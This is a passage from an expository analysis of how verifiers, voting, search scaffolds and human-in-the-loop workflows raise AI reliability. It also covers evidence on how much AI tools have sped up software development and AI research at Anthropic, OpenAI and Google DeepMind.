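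Real verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose one accepts every correct answer but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For the model that is right in 2% of its attempts, 67% of the answers that pass are correct if the verifier passes one wrong answer in 100, but only 29% are if it passes one in 20. More attempts don't raise this share, because the number of wrong answers that pass grows along with the number of right ones. A model that succeeds less often needs a stricter verifier to reach the same share.

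### Voting, and what shared mistakes do to it

Without a verifier, copies of the model can vote. Let three copies answer the same question, each correctly with probability *p*, and take the majority answer. All three are right with probability *p*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), since any one of the three could be the one that errs. Adding these gives

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

If a model is right 99% of the time, a majority vote among three independent answers is right 99.97% of the time. In a task of 100 steps that all have to be right, voting at each step raises the chance of finishing without an error from about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) to about 97%. But if there are only two possible answers and the model is usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

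This calculation assumes that the task can be split into steps whose answers people or software can compare. They can easily check whether three copies of a model chose the same next move in a game, but three drafts of an essay will all differ, so there are no matching answers to count.

Both formulas also assume that errors are independent, but copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy is still right 99% of the time, but half of its errors fall on steps where every copy makes the same error. Three-way voting then completes the 100-step task about 60% of the time instead of 97%, and adding more voters can't raise this above 61%. Repeated attempts with a verifier have a similar limit. If the model has a 4% chance of solving half of its problems on each attempt and no chance of solving the other half, its average success rate is still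 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only 49% of them.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried voting on a very long task. Their system, MAKER, plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier research had found that leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

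MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage. The copy receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but nothing from earlier in the game, so a long history can't interfere with its answer. It returns the next move and the resulting position. At least three copies answer, and the system queries more until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

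The chance that the right answer wins comes from the gambler's ruin, an old problem about a player who wins or loses one coin at a time until reaching a fixed gain or loss. If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power *s* gives the chance of completing *s* steps without an error. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 steps, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk game. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a game a thousand times longer. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and MAKER made every move correctly.

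The errors were not fully independent. MAKER discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than if the errors had been independent, and discarding these answers removed some of those cases. One step still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies of the model read the list backwards and moved the wrong disk. They happened to write down the resulting position in different ways, which split the wrong votes among different answers.

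The experiment's designers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so MAKER substitutes for careful execution but not for finding a plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle, and a model able to write that program would get the same million moves for almost nothing. They chose the puzzle because it makes errors easy to count. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the system that broke problems up by itself multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time, which is less reliable than a pocket calculator. They say it is still an open question whether most valuable work can be divided into such small steps.

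### Searching for the rule behind a puzzle

The first two versions of ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that later added unfamiliar games, consist of puzzles with a partial verifier. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver can test a guessed rule against these pairs before applying it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, was solved by at least two members of the public.

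Program search uses the example pairs as a test. The model writes a short program that might be the rule, and the scaffold runs it on the examples. The scaffold reports any mismatch to the model, which revises the program or writes another. Once a program reproduces all the examples, the scaffold runs it on the new grid. A program can fit all the examples and still be wrong on the new grid, so this verifier lets some wrong answers through.

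In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call such cycles refinement loops and describe them as the main theme of progress in 2025. They verified one such scaffold, made by the company Poetiq, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Combining different models produced a higher score at a similar price. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a score of 72.9%, at $38.90 a puzzle, for a system in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all wrote programs and an evaluator chose among the results. The survey attributes the gain to differences between the models, which would be consistent with different models sharing fewer mistakes. However, the Poetiq test did not use GPT-5.2, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model.

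Search can solve some puzzles even without a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that evolves candidate rules and prefers short ones. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's 2026 leaderboard, evidently because the two methods failed on different puzzles.

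A year after that 24.03%, the winning score on the private puzzles was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so no team could call the best commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. All of them use an openly available Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. One of Frieder's two selected submissions also used weights improved by further training. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices together, so it would be wrong to credit search with the whole rise since 2025.

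### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker is the closest thing to a perfect verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting the person or AI that wrote it.

A checker also lets a search keep the steps it has already proved. If a proof breaks into 1,000 lemmas, or intermediate results, and a model can prove each one on one attempt in ten, its chance of proving them all in a single pass is one in 10 to the power 1,000. If the checker confirms each lemma separately, the model needs about ten attempts per lemma, or about 10,000 in all. This assumes that somebody has already found a plan whose lemmas are true and lead to the theorem.

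On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. Even at one mistake per 100,000 lines, a text of that length would contain about 170 mistakes, and human referees could not realistically find them all. Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it with further computer checks, which also covered a version of only 76,000 lines.

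People did important parts of this work. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, the shared library that defines objects such as the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra axioms. The kernel can't do this, because it tests only whether a proof establishes the statement as written.

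Lean therefore removed the need to trust millions of separate steps, but the ideas came from a mathematician and from a model far stronger than GPT-4.1 mini. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize took this proof, and OpenAI's work on the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised. Nobody has formalised most questions outside mathematics and computing, so a kernel cannot test them.

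### How much a scaffold adds

In 2023 researchers had no common way to compare such additions, since ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a given score with the addition, and a model without it would need an estimated *C*′ of training computing to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

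One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took over 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain from using tools was more than 20 on those tests. The table shows this and three of their other estimates.

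| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times as much |
| An agent scaffold that searches and retries (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times as much |

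Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above five, and training a model to use one typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took most of their numbers from papers by the researchers who introduced each technique, who probably chose tests that suited it. They also stressed that an addition with a gain of five on one test is less useful than five times the training, because extra training tends to help with everything.

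Forecasters can convert a gain from search, checking or tools into time. If developers quadruple training compute every year, a gain equivalent to five times the training compute is worth about 14 months, and one equivalent to 20 times is worth about 26 months. A later model without these additions would catch up after that time, or sooner if training methods also improve.

By 2026 the gains in software engineering looked much smaller. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding scaffolds. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, runs the basic agent loop in about 100 lines of code. Its reported scores on the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The scores come from the developers, who used different models on different dates, so they can't establish that the scaffolds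 are equal, but they do show that a capable model needs very little around it to repair software. This agrees with Liu and Han's finding that switching between popular scaffolds changed about as many results as a rerun did. Barbaste and colleagues think the larger systems mainly add features such as safety controls, failure recovery and cost management.

Even a 100-line scaffold gives the model a command line, so it can run the code and see what breaks. The model would presumably do far worse if it had to write a repair without running anything. Making the scaffold much longer may add little because the first hundred lines already let the model run and test its code.

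Tests on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 gave the opposite result in the same year. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened so far in the game, and the model plans its moves inside the program before making them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Schema reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which inflates the second figure somewhat but is unlikely to explain the whole 82-point gain.

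OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a much simpler change, letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long sessions, also had a large effect. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels with both settings enabled.

### What later models take over

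Scaffolds often supply a procedure, such as "write down the rules, test them, then plan", and a developer can train the next model to follow it without being told. The scaffold helps to produce the training data by generating many attempts, from which the verifier picks the successful ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like them. Frieder's system records its agents' runs in full for this purpose. Chollet and colleagues describe another system, SOAR, that trains a model on the records of its own searches.

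Reasoning models already do a good deal of search themselves. Chollet and colleagues found that, on one puzzle, the ordinary version of Gemini 3 used 96 reasoning tokens and the Deep Think version used 138,000. In transcripts from other models, they found passages in which the model expresses doubt about its current answer and tries an alternative, as a refinement loop would make it do. In January 2026, they predicted that general improvements from scaffolds would become part of commercial AI services, so customers would not have to build them.

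ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good test of that prediction, because its organisers run every model in the same standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. They also publish scores with an adapter that uses the provider's own settings for retaining reasoning and summarising long sessions. The scores below come from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal.

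| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Schema had made earlier models do something similar. With the adapter, which contains no instructions about games, Astra then beat the score that Sol had reached with Schema, so the specialised scaffold's advantage lasted roughly one summer.

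The adapter also lowered the cost of Astra's best run, which was about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 in the standard harness. At the medium reasoning setting, the adapter raised the score from 38.6% to 98.4% and reduced the cost from $48,000 to $19,000, because a model that keeps its earlier work doesn't have to redo it. Poetiq's search had also raised the score, but at 38 times the price.

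But the gap between the columns has not closed. GPT-6.2 Astra still lost 30 points without the adapter. Training can teach a model a procedure, but it can't give the model a record that the harness has discarded or the output of a test it isn't allowed to run. I therefore expect clever instructions to lose their value within a model generation or two, while access to tools, tests and past work stays valuable much longer.

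### Where nothing checks the answer

Chollet and colleagues say current systems can reliably automate a task when the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that can be verified. They add that building verifiers is expensive, specialised work, so automation partly depends on how much people are willing to spend on it. The same verifier that supports a search also supplies the training signal for the next model, so where there is no verifier, both search and the reliable reasoning it stands in for are likely to come later.

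Much work can't be verified quickly or easily. A company learns whether its strategy was sound years afterwards, and can't try 100 strategies to see which one works. A reader can judge an essay, but reading 100 drafts takes longer than writing one. Another copy of the model can judge attempts using few resources, but a misreading that produced a wrong answer may also lead the judge to accept it, so the false-pass rate *f* is highest where the model's mistakes are most common. Often the only good verifier is a person, whose time then limits how many attempts are worth making.

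Tests on easy questions show how much depends on checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools or a scaffold, on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

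The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as solved if at least one of four answers was right, all five scored 100%. When they required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get all four of four independent answers right only 89% of the time.

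The gap was far wider for some of the smaller, faster models. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail, the least consistent succeeded reliably on only 18.6% of the families, yet all 12 solved at least 98.5% of them at least once. A perfect verifier would make the weakest of these models almost as good as the strongest, but a user without one can't tell which of the weaker model's answers to keep.

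The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because each family of questions was built from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. It is better evidence of where models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture can reason about it for a long time without looking again, and a vote among copies that misread it in the same way will confirm the mistake. Checking a count of steaming mugs requires the ability to see them reliably, which the model lacked.

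## People in place of full autonomy

A person can count the steaming mugs in a picture at a glance, so a company that needs those counts could pay someone to do that step and have a model do the rest of the job. In a human-in-the-loop workflow like this, people perform or approve some of the steps, so the AI doesn't need to be able to work without supervision. The workflow's value depends largely on how much work remains for people and how quickly they can do it.

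### The ceiling on partial automation

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a machine does a share *f* of it *s* times as fast as before. The rest still takes 1 − *f*, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 20, the new time is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, and the job goes about 6.9 times as fast. No value of *s* can make the job go more than 10 times as fast, because the human part still takes a tenth of the original time.

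| Share of the work sped up | Gain if that share is 20 times faster | Gain if it is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once the machine is fast, reducing the human share of the work helps more than making the machine faster. If the machine does 90% of the work (*f* = 0.9) at 20 times human speed (*s* = 20), the work as a whole goes 6.9 times faster. Making the machine five times faster raises that gain to 9.2, while halving the human share raises it to 10.3.

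People also spend time writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them. If this adds a fraction *r* of the original time, the denominator becomes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* + *r*. With *r* = 0.1, the gain falls from 6.9 to 4.1. If *r* is larger than *f*(1 − 1/*s*), the fraction of the original time that the machine saves, the job takes longer than it would without the machine.

A tenfold ceiling still leaves room for large change. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, it takes nearly a century to rise 6.9-fold. AI that produced the same rise across most of the economy within a decade or two would surely meet Karnofsky's broad definition of transformative AI, even if people still did a tenth of the old work. If AI could speed up only half of the economy's work, the ceiling would be twofold, which 2% annual growth reaches in 35 years.

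People also substitute better for full autonomy when they can do their share of the work in parallel. A taxi company can hire more staff to help more cars, since one ride doesn't depend on another. But a laboratory that needs the result of each experiment to design the next can't shorten the wait by hiring more people.

### Bottleneck tasks

Economists have a broader version of this argument. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when productivity rises unevenly, the slowest sectors can hold back the whole economy. The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. AI that makes writing 100 times faster might only double the economy, because people still need buildings and construction is no faster. The formula gives the same answer if each activity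 starts with half of the work. As writing becomes cheap, construction also takes a growing share of spending, much as healthcare and education have in rich countries.

Research also has bottlenecks. An essay in The Gradient describes a project in which scientists must both summarise papers and pipette fluids. If AI takes over the summaries, the pipetting still limits how many projects the laboratory can finish. Matt Clancy, an economist quoted in the essay, argues that if some part of invention resists automation, there will be "no acceleration at all", rather than slower acceleration. On this view, automating a fixed share of research speeds it up once, and the pace then levels off.

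Scientists' use of AI is uneven in this way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when a request demanded more expertise. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validation as the likely bottleneck, since agents may propose far more ideas than scientists can test.

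One reply to the bottleneck argument is that people change what they do when one part of the work becomes cheap. The ceiling formula assumes that a job needs all of its parts in fixed proportions. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, allow for some flexibility through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an economy shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper. They set it at 0.5, where zero would mean fixed proportions. In a simplified version of their model, with labour as the only input and workers free to change tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of

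1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/√*s*)².

With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 20, the result is about 11 instead of 6.9, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. At an elasticity of one or more, there is no ceiling. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, so the evidence does not settle how tightly bottlenecks constrain the economy.

Korinek and colleagues' full model also includes capital, job searches and the gradual adoption of AI. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. People still do the rest of the cognitive work, and the model leaves out advances in robotics, so a very large economic effect doesn't require full autonomy. In the modest scenario, AI adds only 1.6%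 to GDP by 2030. Korinek and colleagues don't assign a probability to either scenario.

Their results for research support the bottleneck argument. Even in the extreme scenario, faster discovery of new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They describe this as probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

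Organisations can also redesign the work around a bottleneck. When factories first switched from steam to electricity, many owners installed one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose much more after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of materials, which took about 40 years. The economic historian Paul David described this in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. A laboratory with cheap analysis could similarly run fewer, better-chosen experiments, or buy a pipetting robot. But a trial that measures five-year survival will still take at least five years.

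The human share also doesn't have to stay the same. If it halves every year from 10%, the ceiling doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40. Clancy's conclusion applies when automation stops short of some essential task, but a long period of rapid growth could come before that point. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes such a path as one of several possibilities. In it, research speeds up in every field but still needs humans, and AI's own abilities explode only later.

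### Robotaxis, shops and remote-controlled robots

Companies have already sold services in which remote workers fill the gaps in a machine's abilities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is the best example of one where people's share of the work has fallen. For years it put a safety driver in each test car. It opened fully driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and in February 2026 it said about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants don't normally drive. When a situation is unclear, such as whether a lane is closed, the car sends them a query, and its software determines how to use the answer.

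The ratio leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. A missing ability that seems trivial can stop the service until a person supplies it. In early 2026, for example, Waymo was paying delivery workers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open, because a car can't leave with a door ajar.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. But *The New York Times* counted all operations staff and reported about 1.5 workers per car, so removing the driver had not yet saved much labour. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing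 competition and the time and money needed to expand.

A small pool of helpers works only if the machines don't all need help at once. Waymo's 70 assistants could attend to at most 2.3% of its cars at a time. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at junctions that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked streets. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them got through. The outage broke the assumption that cars need help independently of one another, just as a shared mistake breaks the assumption of independent errors when copies of one model vote.

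Amazon's Just Walk Out system used cameras and shelf sensors to charge shoppers without a checkout. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that workers, many of them in India, had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50. Amazon disputed this and said reviewers checked only a small minority of visits, while other workers labelled data to train the system. In 2024 Amazon also replaced the system in its larger US grocery shops with trolleys that scan items, saying that customers wanted to see their spending as they shopped. It continued to sell the technology to other businesses, such as shops in stadiums and airports. The reliance on human reviewers may have contributed to the withdrawal, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much.

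Remote control can also let a robot do work that its software can't. The Japanese company Telexistence has robots that restock drinks in convenience stores in Japan. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each watched about 50 robots and took over about 4% of the time, for instance when a robot dropped a can. 1X, which began taking orders for a household humanoid that October, had a remote operator control the robot throughout a demonstration for *The Wall Street Journal*. Using one operator per robot can move work to a country with lower wages, but it doesn't reduce the amount of human work.

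| System | People to machines, or share of cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | 1 assistant to 43 cars in 2026 | Human share fell from one driver per car |
| Telexistence shelf-stocking robots | 1 operator to about 50 robots in 2025 | In use; earlier ratios unknown |
| 1X household robot | 1 operator to 1 robot in a 2025 demonstration | On sale, with remote control for unfamiliar chores |
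| Cruise robotaxis | 1 assistant to 15–20 cars in 2023, 1.5 staff per car in all | Abandoned in 2024 |
| Just Walk Out in Amazon's grocery shops | 70% of sales reviewed in 2022, a figure Amazon disputes | Withdrawn from these shops in 2024 |

Starsky Robotics relied most directly on people, planning for lorries to drive themselves on motorways while remote drivers handled the first and last miles. In 2019 one of its lorries drove about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody inside. But the lorries still had to handle everything between the first and last miles safely, and the company ran out of money before they could. It closed in 2020, and its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that the software had improved far more slowly than the industry had expected.

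These cases are too few to give a success rate, and companies tend to publish ratios when they look good. The cases do suggest that having people do part of the work is easier to sustain as a temporary arrangement. Waymo's wealthy owner paid for a driver in every car for years, and their help also showed engineers what to fix.

### Experienced developers with AI tools

Software development is a better place to measure how much work supervision takes, because researchers can assign the same kind of task with and without AI. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant,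 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a good deal of time prompting for, waiting for and reading code they then threw away. A tool that writes code much faster than a person can still slow that person down if supervising it takes more time than it saves. As an invented example, suppose AI made 30% of the work three times as fast, which would save 20% of the original time. If supervising it added 39% of the original time, the job would take 19% longer.

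The trial was probably a hard test for AI. The developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. An agent working for a newcomer would have had more to contribute.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR warned that both results probably understated the benefit. Some developers had refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

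The tools of early 2025 slowed these developers down, and those of late 2025 probably sped them up, so the direction of change is fairly clear, though its size isn't. Neither trial tested the much stronger agents of late 2026, and researchers will struggle to find developers for a future trial who will work without them.

Faster coding has shifted human work from writing code to reviewing it. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies code review as the next bottleneck. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI produced 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026, and that human developers reviewed it. In one complex code migration, agents and developers together worked six times as fast as the company had managed a year earlier. Migrations suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what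 the new one should do.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies use these tools to develop their next models, so speeding up that work could make every later ability arrive sooner. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two opposing views in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a Georgetown University workshop. Some observers expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool. By late 2026 the companies had published enough data to compare, though they measure different things.

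Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff came to do less of its coding. Until 2023 they wrote the code themselves, then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write entire files. By May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase, and output per engineer had grown eightfold.

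This need not contradict Amodei's February estimate of a 15 to 20% overall speed-up. By the ceiling formula, an eightfold gain on 19% of the work speeds up the whole by 20%, while doubling the overall pace would require the same gain on 57% of the work. The increase in code may also overstate the increase in useful code.

OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy models. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

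OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* report on where its agents helped and where they fell short. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Some top researchers used $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which can cost far more than the person directing them.

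Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that in OpenAI's data, researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and the lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This pattern suggests a bottleneck, which may be a shortage of computing power for experiments, or of researchers' time to design them and interpret the results.

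Google DeepMind published the most sceptical estimate. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and that humans remained involved even where some components were becoming automated. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high capability score to more computing power and investment.

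The 88% is the share of changes that people took part in, not their share of the work. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a person mostly rewrote. If people supplied a tenth of the original labour on each change they took part in, and none on the others, the human share of the labour would be 8.8% and the ceiling about 11. If they supplied half, the share would be 44% and the ceiling 2.3. A company that wants to know how close it is to large gains should record the minutes people spend, not just whether they took part.

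Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI now does a lot of the work that keeps progress on its usual path. Each new advance may take more effort than the last, in which case much more output is needed just to maintain the pace. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October finding, which rests on a structured assessment.

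| Company | Growth in one activity | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output per engineer up eightfold by May 2026 | 15–20% faster, by Amodei's estimate in February; close to twice as fast in a later METR report |
| OpenAI | Code per contributor up about eightfold between July and November | "Meaningfully accelerating", with no single figure |
| Google DeepMind | AI wrote most production code by October | No significant acceleration |

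The METR estimate of close to twofold comes from a report on Anthropic that Grendel1209 discusses. Grendel1209 doubts it because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should have seen a similar gain. In a comment on the same METR report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models and before coding agents were much use. Anthropic's scores sped up in a similar way in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later and, if so, coding agents explain less of the jump in its progress.

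Benchmarks also exaggerate how long agents can work alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with figures from inside companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and people have to step in much sooner than the benchmark scores suggest.

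AI assistance has therefore changed how researchers spend their days far more than it has demonstrably changed the pace of research. An overall gain of 20% would still matter, since a year's work would take ten months. But it would be far less than the runaway acceleration that some forecasts expect once AI can do research alone.

### The hard cases left for people

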